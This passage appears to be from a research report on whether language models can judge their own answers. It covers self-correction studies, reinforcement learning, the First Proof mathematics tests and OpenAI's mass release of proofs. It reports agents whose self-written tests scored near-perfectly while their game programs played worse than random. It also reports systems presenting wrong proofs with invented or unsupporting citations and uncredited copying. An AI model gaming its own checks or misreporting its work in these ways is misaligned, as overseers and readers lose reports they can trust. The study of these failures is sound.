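and the gap for a whole test is the average over its questions. With p = 0.4, a = 0.8 and f = 0.3, half of the answers survive and 64% of the survivors are right, so the gap is 24 points.

The gap is zero if the model accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones. It is also zero if the answers are all right or all wrong, because filtering then can't change the share that are right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same name for the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answers. A better judge shrinks the gap as they define it but widens the gap as defined here.

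*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between recognising a good answer and producing one. A computational gap arises when a solution is easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. An aesthetic gap is like recognising great prose without being able to write it. A factual gap is like recognising a name on a list that you couldn't have recalled.

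In one study of the gap between recognising a correct fact and producing it, eight open models were trained on invented facts, for example that something called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. In each case the model learned to recognise the right answer before it could produce it. With enough training it could do both, and in most cases the gap closed. Training on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the old answers faster than they lost the ability to recognise them.

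Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise facts with little online coverage. They could recognise but not recall facts with moderate coverage, and could do both when coverage was ample. So the models were no better at recognising than recalling obscure facts, which they most need to check, or famous ones, which they already get right. In the earlier example of unknown birthdays, self-checking would have worked no better than guessing.

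A model can also still accept an outdated belief when it checks answers. When Davidson and colleagues trained models to replace one invented fact with another, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct when asked. A scientist with the same problem would announce a new theory but still approve papers that assume the old one.

### What reinforcement learning adds

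Reinforcement learning builds judgement into the model that generates the answers, but researchers dispute whether it teaches the model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with rewards based on known answers or software tests. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the share of problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher before the training than after it.

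Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its accuracy with one attempt is 10%, and with 100 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves one of them 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its accuracy has risen to 40%, but its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once, has fallen to 50% with 100 attempts. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage at 256 attempts fell steadily.

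The training procedure probably explains part of the loss. Yue and colleagues drew eight answers to each problem at a time. A method the model tries 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of such batches, so it seldom earns a reward. Meanwhile, training makes the more common methods more likely and the rare one less likely. Drawing 32 answers at a time preserved slightly more coverage. Making the trained model's output more random also helped a little, but didn't restore the lost coverage.

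Yue and colleagues conclude that this training brings out abilities the original model already had. They checked some of the original models' rare successes by hand and found that most contained valid reasoning. Their results fit the idea that good judgement can look like an ability to produce good ideas. A trained model seldom proposes an approach that used to fail, much as Simonton's chemist never considers phlogiston. But training may also remove an approach that rarely works but is the only one that solves a particular problem.

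*Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised coverage at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a related method to raise both single-attempt accuracy and coverage at 256 attempts. The method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This shows that coverage doesn't have to fall during reinforcement learning, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher.

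A better objection to drawing a sharp line between new abilities and old ones is that becoming more reliable at old ones can, in practice, produce a new one. Suppose a proof needs twenty steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it will produce the proof more than a third of the time. Yue and colleagues worked with fairly small models and short training runs, and they leave open whether much longer training could expand coverage.

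### Training on a model's own verdicts

All of that training relied on known answers or tests. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, replaced these with the model's own verdicts. They used puzzles in which each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out which from what the characters say. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, solved 31.0% of the puzzles before any training, 44.8% after training on its own verdicts with the best method, and 53.3% after training on the true answers. Training on its own verdicts therefore produced about 60% of the gain from training on the true answers.

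The result depended heavily on the size of the model. A 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from judging its own answers, going from 7.8% to 8.4%. A 12-billion-parameter model that could criticise and revise its answers over several rounds reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. These puzzles are a favourable case, since a solver can check a solution one statement at a time. On broader reasoning tests the gains were modest, and performance sometimes got worse.

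Sun and colleagues offer a mathematical model of why such training levels off. In it, improvement depends on the gap in quality between a language model's ordinary answers and the ones it picks. Training on the picks improves the ordinary answers faster than it improves the picks, so the gap shrinks and progress slows. If ordinary answers start 10 points behind and improve twice as fast, they catch up after gaining 20 points, and then training stops helping.

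This matches the shape of the curves that Sun and colleagues measured, but two features of their model limit what we can conclude from it. It levels off because they assumed that ordinary answers improve faster than the picked ones. They also measured quality by the probability the language model gives its answers, and a language model can give a wrong answer a very high probability. Outside information overcomes the levelling off by improving the picks directly.

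### Asking a model to look again

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues at Google found that language models largely couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that asking them to try could make their answers worse. Chen and colleagues say this result changed the field. Most later systems give the model something to check against, such as a program run or a web search, and few researchers still propose unaided revision for open-ended reasoning. Such revision works better when the task has explicit requirements that the model can check one by one. Chen and colleagues also describe a study of literary translation in which revision mostly improved fluency and style, with much less effect on faithfulness to the original.

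Revision is most likely to lower accuracy when a model is already accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time, and on review it spoils 5% of its right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones, it loses 4.5 percentage points of accuracy and gains only 2. To benefit from review, a model this accurate has to change its answers very rarely.

Repeating the request doesn't seem to help either. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small models to improve their answers ten times, on tasks that included arithmetic and programming. The amount of text that changed per round fell by 55% between the early and late rounds, while accuracy stayed level or dropped slightly. When DeVilling added one outside check, such as a calculation, after a few rounds, the next revision changed more of the text. That doesn't show that the answer improved, because the main measure counts edits, not mistakes.

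More thinking can help a model without new evidence when the answer follows from what it already knows, provided that the second attempt does something different from the first. A person who adds up a column of figures twice has no new evidence the second time, yet often finds a mistake. The DeepSeek model in an earlier section counted letters correctly by spelling out the word, also without outside information. DeVilling's claim that a system without new evidence can only preserve its ignorance is therefore too strong.

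Stronger models might be worse at correcting the mistakes they do make. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems and asked them to review their wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers | Repaired on review |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 (17%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 45 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29%) |

Li suggests that strong models have few slips in arithmetic left to fix, so most of their remaining errors come from misunderstanding the problem. That is plausible, and it would mean that self-checking helps less as models improve. But five repairs out of 30 errors are far too few to establish a trend, and the models classified their own errors. Some of the DeepSeek answers marked wrong may also have been right. Brown and colleagues found one wrong official answer among 128 problems from the same collection. At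 that rate, about four of Li's 500 problems would have wrong official answers, which could account for a noticeable part of DeepSeek's 30 errors. DeepSeek still ended up with by far the fewest wrong answers.

Li's results also suggest that noticing an error and repairing it are separate skills. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong answers wrong but repaired only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku called only 10% of its wrong answers wrong but repaired 29%, presumably by solving some problems again without noticing the original error. The 82% doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 was good at spotting errors, because Li measured it only on wrong answers, where a model that calls everything wrong would score 100%.

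### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to fix an error because it doesn't know better or because nothing prompts it to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by putting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contains the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui inserted the same sentence into the model's own reply and let the model continue from there. A model that corrects the user but not itself clearly has the knowledge. Tsui defines the blind spot as

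$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after its own error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}$$

so a model that recovers from 80% of users' errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%.

The test used three sets of errors, from trivial slips to real mistakes that language models had made in long solutions. Across 14 open models that weren't trained for extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, recovered from 57% of the errors in its own replies without the added word and 90% with it. The related reasoning model R1 recovered from 91% without the added word.

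Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The examples developers use to teach models to answer questions are mostly polished, and in five popular collections the typical example contains no word like "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of reasoning models' output, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of the examples were about mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of correcting errors.

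These results are easy to over-interpret because Tsui planted the errors. When Tsui instead took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. So at least that share of these mistakes came from failing to use knowledge the models had. The other 90% or so may have come from lacking the knowledge, in which case prompting the models to reconsider would not fix them.

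Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so a model that changed its answer after every "Wait" might do well here but replace right answers with wrong ones elsewhere. The ability that would remove the bottleneck is knowing when to say "wait".

### Tests that an agent writes for itself

A programmer can turn a vague worry about a program into a test and run it. An agent can do this too, but if it writes both the program and the test, its misunderstandings can end up in both. The test may then not be an independent check, even though a computer runs the code.

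In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both its program and the tests that scored it. The researchers separately measured how well the program played under somewhat different conditions that the model never saw. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 played worse than random. GPT-5.5's program for the submarine game Seaquest got a perfect score on the model's own tests but no points in the game, where random play earns about 68.

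Some models never found a good way to play, which is partly a failure of generation, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one run of the bat-and-ball game Breakout, the program's real score climbed to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The tests the agent wrote for itself gave near-perfect results throughout, so it had no reason to go back to its best version.

Guo and colleagues also prove a simple limit on what such an agent can know. Let α be the chance that it rejects a change that does no harm, and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

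$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the agent's evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Suppose harmless changes always pass the agent's tests and harmful ones pass 90% of the time. If the agent sees nothing else, TV is 0.1 and its two error rates must add up to at least 90%. Tossing a coin would give 100%. Thinking harder about the same test results can't beat this limit, though writing a more revealing test could.

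To address this, the researchers compared each new program with the previous one in a hidden trial and told the agent only whether it had passed. If the new program was clearly worse, the system went back to the old one. This raised the final Breakout score for all six models tested, including from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. Showing the agent its trial scores made the result worse for five of the six, which is consistent with over-optimisation, although each average comes from only three runs.

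The outside check accounts for less of the gain in a fairer comparison, where each system could propose the same number of changes. The average final score for four models was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests were used to decide when to go back to an earlier version, and 15.4 with the hidden trial. Most of the gain in this small comparison came from being able to undo a change, and the agents' tests, though poor, were often good enough for that.

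### Teaching models to check themselves

Reasoning models are the best evidence that self-checking can improve. They write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning rewards them when the answer is right, however many wrong turns they took. This training therefore encourages them to abandon bad approaches. Tsui found little or no blind spot in these models, and some were better at correcting their own errors than a user's. The negative results from 2023 to 2025 mostly come from models without this training, so they are weak evidence about the best current ones.

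Bad reasoning can lead to a right final answer, and a proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, to judge proofs as well as write them. The developers first trained a checker on proofs that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1. Such a checker can give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the flaw it reports, so they trained a second checker to tell whether the reported flaws were real. Then they trained a model to write proofs, using the first checker's grades as its reward. The model also had to grade its own proof, and it received a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for wrongly claiming that the proof was correct.

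Given a lot of computing time to refine its proofs, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Self-checking worked much better here than in any of the revision experiments. But the system's ability to judge proofs came originally from experts' grades, and competition proofs have fairly clear standards. A developer would struggle to collect similar grades for research ideas, because experts often can't tell for years which ones are good.

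Some people who study AI safety think language models can seem brilliant and careless at the same time largely because they lack such skills. People learn to notice when a step needs a second look, when a line of thought is going nowhere, and when to stop and plan. With practice these habits become automatic, so people rarely write them down, and the text that models learn from contains far more conclusions than accounts of how people managed the thinking behind them. On this view, developers could supply the missing habits through training, or through software that makes a model pause and review its work. Better self-monitoring might also make AI systems safer, because they would produce convincing nonsense less often and could catch actions that they would reject on reflection. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) offers some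 support. It compared the written reasoning of 18 models with that of people thinking aloud about the same problems, and found that the people monitored and organised their thinking more.

Tsui's training experiment fits this argument well, since a few thousand examples were enough to change the habit. The argument is harder to reconcile with the real errors that models couldn't catch even in a user's message, because a reminder to check doesn't help a model that can't recognise the error. A model rewarded for pleasing people may also learn to tell them what they want to hear, even when it could have recognised the answer as nonsense. That problem should be smaller in work such as programming and mathematics, where the reward can depend on whether the answer is right.

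## Proofs of unpublished problems: the First Proof tests

Competition problems come with marking schemes, and developers can train a model on large numbers of graded solutions. Research problems are much harder to use as a test. An AI may have read the solution to a published problem, and an open problem has no known solution to compare the AI's proof with. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians avoided both difficulties in a project called *First Proof*, which used problems they had solved but not yet published (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026).

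Each First Proof problem came up in a mathematician's own work, and its solution has never appeared online or in a talk. An AI system has to write a complete proof, and experts in the field have to read it. The test can therefore measure how often a system is right and how often it presents a wrong proof as correct.

First Proof covers only part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues call proving a given statement the last and best-defined stage of research, after somebody has chosen the question and invented the concepts for tackling it. Many of the first problems were small steps in longer papers. Wolf thinks the hard part is asking the question, which First Proof can't test. The organisers wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or definitions.

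### The first batch, February 2026

The first batch had ten problems, each with a human proof of about five pages or less. The organisers published the problems with encrypted solutions, gave everyone about a week to try them, and released the solutions on 13 February. Beforehand, they had tested many of the problems on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, then among the best public models. The models got one attempt at each problem and struggled with many of them. The organisers expected that a conversation would have produced better answers, but they allowed only one attempt to keep the procedure clear.

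OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The company initially thought six of the ten proofs were likely to be correct, but one of the six turned out to be wrong. That is a fairly good record for research mathematics, though anyone who wanted to build on one of the six would still have had to check it first. The verdicts were the company's, so they aren't a clean measure of how well the model judged its own work. The organisers didn't grade any submissions in this round and couldn't verify how much help people had given the models.

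### The second batch, June 2026

The second round was much stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran every system themselves, with 24 hours for the ten problems and no human help. The human proofs of these problems were up to eight pages long. About 30 specialists graded the results, with two or three reading each proof, and the organisers identified the systems to them only by animal code names. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

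The referees could accept a proof as essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it. The first two grades counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee trusted any mathematician in the field to fix it without a further check. Referees had to give a correct proof at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written or referenced.

One entrant was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received each problem with a prompt. The others were *harnesses* built by university teams. A harness is software that calls one or more models many times, typically to split a problem into steps and check the work.

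| Place | System | Main model | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186 |
| 2 | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 |
| 3 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 |
| 4 | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,014 |

Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that ProofCouncil got "six or seven" of the ten problems right. The organisers' later figures imply that it got seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got five. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on one problem because of a technical fault. Momus came last, but at least four of its calls to the model showed signs of a fault that corrupted the run, so its rank is weak evidence about its design.

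Together, the four systems produced passing proofs for seven of the ten problems. The best attempts on two others needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining one, a question in metric geometry by Larry Guth of MIT. Guth had solved it as a postdoc in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it.

The comparison between ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro comes close to the first section's test of improving the checker while keeping the generator. Both relied mainly on the same model, but ProofCouncil added a panel of three leading chatbots that reviewed and refined the answers, according to Wang (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* ("Results of the most demanding mathematics test yet"). ProofCouncil solved one or two more problems at 27 times the cost. We can't tell how much of that gain came from checking, because refining an answer also means proposing new steps,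 and calling a model many times gives it many more chances to produce a good idea.

The failures also had more than one cause. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Nature that on some unsolved problems the AI never came up with the one clever idea the human proof needed. On others, he said, it was heading in the right direction but couldn't work out all the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the proofs of the unsolved problems were further from anything in the published literature, and doubted that the problems were necessarily harder. This fits the view that the systems lacked ideas on at least some of the problems.

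Some of the successes count against that view. One system solved a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation by a route that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. The three mathematicians who set the problem had needed four to five weeks and a mix of specialities to solve it. But the systems usually did best when a problem resembled something already published. Richard Schwartz of Brown University set a variant of his recent theorem about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof to the new setting.

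### What the wrong proofs looked like

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the AI systems tended to give meticulous detail for the routine parts of an argument and pass quickly over the hardest steps. A system might write that the key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cite a paper that didn't contain it. A reader who samples a few lines will probably find them correct, because the gaps tend to be in the steps that take the most expertise to check.

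One problem shows the difference between an honest partial answer and nonsense. Suppose several people own shares in a company, and each independently attends a meeting with probability p. For which values of p will those present own at least a fraction p of the shares with probability at least p, however the shares are divided? The mathematicians who set the problem, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove that this condition holds only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected it holds for p up to 1/3, but thought proving that might be as hard as settling a related conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

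ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It proved that the statement holds when p is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and also for fractions such as 2/7 and 2/9, cases that appeared to be new. It missed the link to the old conjecture, which would have settled the very small values of p, but all three referees passed the proof with minor revisions. The UCLA harness also established where the statement fails, but it based the rest of its argument on a false comparison theorem, for which the referees constructed an explicit counterexample. It presented this theorem and another key step as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the papers it cited. All three referees rejected the proof.

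On a problem in computability theory, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. It added an unnecessary condition and spent most of the proof verifying it. People also set out to prove false statements. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove something about the objects in another of the ten problems, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. Unlike Momus, they changed their minds before showing anyone the result.

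The referees also found many problems with the references, which ought to be among the easier things to check. They flagged citations that were wrong, were invented or didn't support the claim in six of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten submissions, compared with two each for the two harnesses built on the same model. Failure to credit earlier work was even more common. Parts of ProofCouncil's solution to the Möbius problem followed Schwartz's paper almost line by line, down to the labels in his diagrams, without citing it.

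ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had little encouragement to report that it couldn't solve a problem. OpenAI's prompt told it to work very hard and "do not return until a complete proof is achieved," and the grading scheme gave no credit for a blank answer. The four systems submitted 39 of a possible 40 proofs, and the missing one was due to a technical fault in ProofCouncil. However, Momus did label its attempt at the Möbius problem as only partial.

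### The third batch, October 2026

By the autumn the organisers wanted to discourage this sort of guessing, so the referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1. A wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. A submission counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. According to First Proof (2026), testing took place from 2 to 5 October, and each system again had 24 hours and no human input. The problems were new, and their human proofs could be up to 12 pages long. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the answers, and the organisers released the results on 14 October.

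First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on its own. ProofCouncil returned with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and MerLean, a new harness, used two OpenAI models. Siege was Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 5.5, its own model. Humanize was built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The counts below combine First Proof's results with those in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

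| System | Correct | Submitted but below 0.5 | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil solved all but one, a problem about geodesic boundaries, which GPT-6 Astra solved on its own.

Four of the five systems answered every problem. Of the 45 submissions, 22 fell below the threshold. Some of these may have been openly incomplete proofs rather than confident errors, but all ten of Humanize's submissions contained major errors. With a penalty of up to one point, submitting a proof improves the expected score only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong, so Humanize should have submitted nothing. GPT-6 Astra was right 70% of the time, so it had good reason to answer every problem unless it could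 identify its three weak proofs.

Siege was the only system that left problems blank, and it left five. Two of them were problems that another system, described below, couldn't solve within its first time limit, which suggests that Siege had some sense of which ones were hard. ProofCouncil, however, solved at least four of the five. Siege's abstentions spared the referees some bad proofs, but only three of the five proofs it submitted were correct, a lower share than ProofCouncil or GPT-6 Astra managed without declining any problems. The comparison is a little unfair to Siege, because ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean could search the web.

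OpenAI's entry failed on five problems in June and three in October. It answered every problem both times, so it improved by solving more problems, not by holding back weak proofs. GPT-6 Astra alone solved as many problems in October, for $36, as ProofCouncil had in June for $3,186. If the two sets of problems were about equally hard, four months of progress in the underlying models raised the score as much as all of ProofCouncil's machinery had. A better model can also check its own steps better, so these results don't show whether the new models improved mainly at having ideas or at rejecting bad ones.

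ProofCouncil, which added extra steps to GPT-6 Astra, solved two more problems than that model did alone, though it cost $1,888, about 52 times as much. Its use of models from three companies may have helped, since their mistakes are more likely to differ, but First Proof didn't test a version with a single company's models. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra together with a model called GPT-6.1 Sol and solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so adding steps to a good model can evidently make its results worse.

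Citations improved but remained a weak point. The reviewers judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition, and badly explained proofs take longer to referee.

Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A system that solves seven of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra had different results on only four problems, and ProofCouncil won three of those. If the two systems had been equally likely to win each of the four, ProofCouncil would have had a 31% chance of winning at least three. The difference between nine correct proofs and seven could therefore easily be luck, although the difference between nine and none is far too large to be luck.

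Comparisons across the year are even less reliable, because the problems, the length limit and the grading all changed along with the models. In February the strongest public models struggled with many five-page lemmas. By October the best system solved nine problems with proofs of up to twelve pages. The reviewers thought Humanize was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of the previous December, so one kind of system's result may not indicate how well another kind would do, even in the same week.

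### Can models check these proofs?

First Proof depends on dozens of specialists, which makes it far too slow to filter AI proofs in large numbers. Jiang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the UCLA harness, tried to give much of this work to models. In their system, Ansatz, several copies of a model work on a problem in parallel. When one produces a candidate proof, it submits the proof to a separate verifier, a fresh copy that takes no part in the search. If the verifier accepts the proof, the system stores the result as a fact that later proofs can use. If the verifier later rejects the proof, the system removes the result and everything that relied on it.

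They tested what the separation contributes by having the workers judge their own submissions on the June problems, using the verifier's review instructions. The workers rejected 3 of 831 submissions, or about 0.4%. A fresh verifier then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, almost 10%. The workers and the verifier were the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tsui similarly found that language models tend to miss their own errors. The 206 weren't a random sample, though, and no expert checked which judgments were right, so some of the 20 rejections could be mistaken.

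One of the disputed results brought down a whole solution, cutting the number of problems solved under self-review from seven to six. Jiang and colleagues also removed other parts of the system one at a time:

| Part removed | June problems passed |
|---|---|
| The structured record of accepted facts | 8 |
| The map of approaches tried and the model that rates them | 7 |
| The separate verifier | 6 |
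| A strategy adviser | 6 |

Removing the strategy adviser, which suggests what to try, hurt performance as much as removing the verifier. The full system passed all ten problems, one with a partial result, but it had different workers and stopping rules, so the size of the drop isn't reliable. The passes, which were graded by a model, include Guth's problem, on which the June systems made no progress. That proof is hard to assess until specialists have read it.

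The October problems give a rough check on the verifier. Using GPT-6 Astra for both the workers and the verifier, Ansatz accepted its own solutions to nine of the ten problems, the same nine that human referees judged ProofCouncil to have solved. A second model compared Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers, but no expert graded the proofs. On the tenth problem, geodesic boundaries, Ansatz used about 83 million tokens over roughly nine hours, more than on any other problem, and its verifier never accepted a solution. In this case, at least, Ansatz did not pass off its best attempt as a proof just because it had put in a lot of effort.

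Ansatz couldn't use a strict verifier to determine which facts were worth proving. The verifier accepted 5,013 facts on the June batch, and 4,102 of them concerned the shareholders' meeting, the one problem that Ansatz solved only in part. Guth's problem accounted for another 586.

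## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, the day after testing ended for First Proof's third batch, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. That is far too many for specialists to referee one by one, as they did for First Proof, but OpenAI also supplied versions of many of the proofs for the proof checker Lean. The release is therefore a large natural experiment in which a strong generator had an exact checker for some of its results but not others.

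Kakaes, in *Transformation*, reported in September that 10,000 AI agents running the same model under OpenAI's mathematicians had found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. That settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The October results took much less computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from one prompt to one agent.

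### From 4,000 problems to 372 results

OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the released results in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results.

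| Stage | Number | Share of problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Results released | 372 | 9% |
| Presented as full solutions | about 234 | 6% |
| Released with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a reader can often confirm with a calculation. Most are general arguments, which someone has to follow from beginning to end. The model therefore didn't succeed mainly by searching for objects that are easy to check.

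It is hard to say whether 9% is a high rate. Leech and colleagues contrast it with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the two rates are comparable only if the problems were about equally hard and the model spent about as long on them. The 372 results cover 90 of the open problems that AI models had ranked as the "top 500" in mathematics. The model therefore made progress on at least 18% of the problems it attempted from that list, which is at least twice its overall rate. Famous problems are unlikely to be easier than obscure ones, but they have larger literatures for a model to draw on, and OpenAI may have spent more computing on them. OpenAI says that at least one of the best-known results didn't come from its standard procedure. To learn how the model does on mathematics in general, somebody outside the company would have to test it on randomly chosen open conjectures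 and report every failure.

The cut from 4,000 problems to 372 is the important step for the dispute about judgement, but OpenAI's statement doesn't explain how the company made it. The published results are consistent with two explanations. The model may have reported on its own that it had failed on the other 3,600 or so problems. That would be a great improvement on the June First Proof systems, which almost never declined. Or it may have written thousands of confident proofs, most of which a second model, Lean or a person then rejected.

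If nearly all the results are right, the whole process must have been strict. Suppose the model wrote correct proofs for 350 problems and a wrong proof for each of the other 3,650, and a filter then accepted all the correct ones.

| Share of wrong proofs the filter accepts | Wrong proofs released | Share of the release that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 180 | 34% |
| 1% | about 37 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 4 | 1% |

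So a release with only a handful of errors would require a filter that stops about 999 in every thousand bad proofs, or a model that returns no proof for most of the problems it can't solve. The company warned readers that it hadn't reached that level of accuracy. The repository's introduction, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science results and some related ones, describes the manuscripts as being at different stages of verification and adds that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

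This warning is honest, and most of the First Proof systems offered less. But it covers more than 200 results at once, without identifying which ones to doubt.

### One wrong sign

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the withdrawn manuscripts concerns "Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is another Millennium Prize problem.

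A wrong sign can do this much damage because many arguments need two terms to cancel. If the terms are equal, subtracting one from the other gives zero, and later steps can use that zero. If the sign should have been a plus, the terms add up instead, and the steps that relied on the zero no longer follow. The error is a single symbol, and the steps around it may all be correct.

Mathematicians often make the same mistake, but they seldom publish hundreds of linked papers in one day. In OpenAI's collection, four other papers cite the main result about prime numbers. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results in the release. If each of these three papers independently had a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the final conclusion would have only about an 86% chance of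 being safe. OpenAI withdrew the dependent papers along with the faulty one, much as Ansatz removes every fact that relied on a rejected result.

The manuscript with the sign error almost certainly had no complete Lean proof, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step. The two papers that depend on it may have had one, since a formal proof can assume an earlier theorem. Lean would then correctly confirm that the conclusion follows if the earlier theorem is true, but this is of little use once the proof of that theorem has failed.

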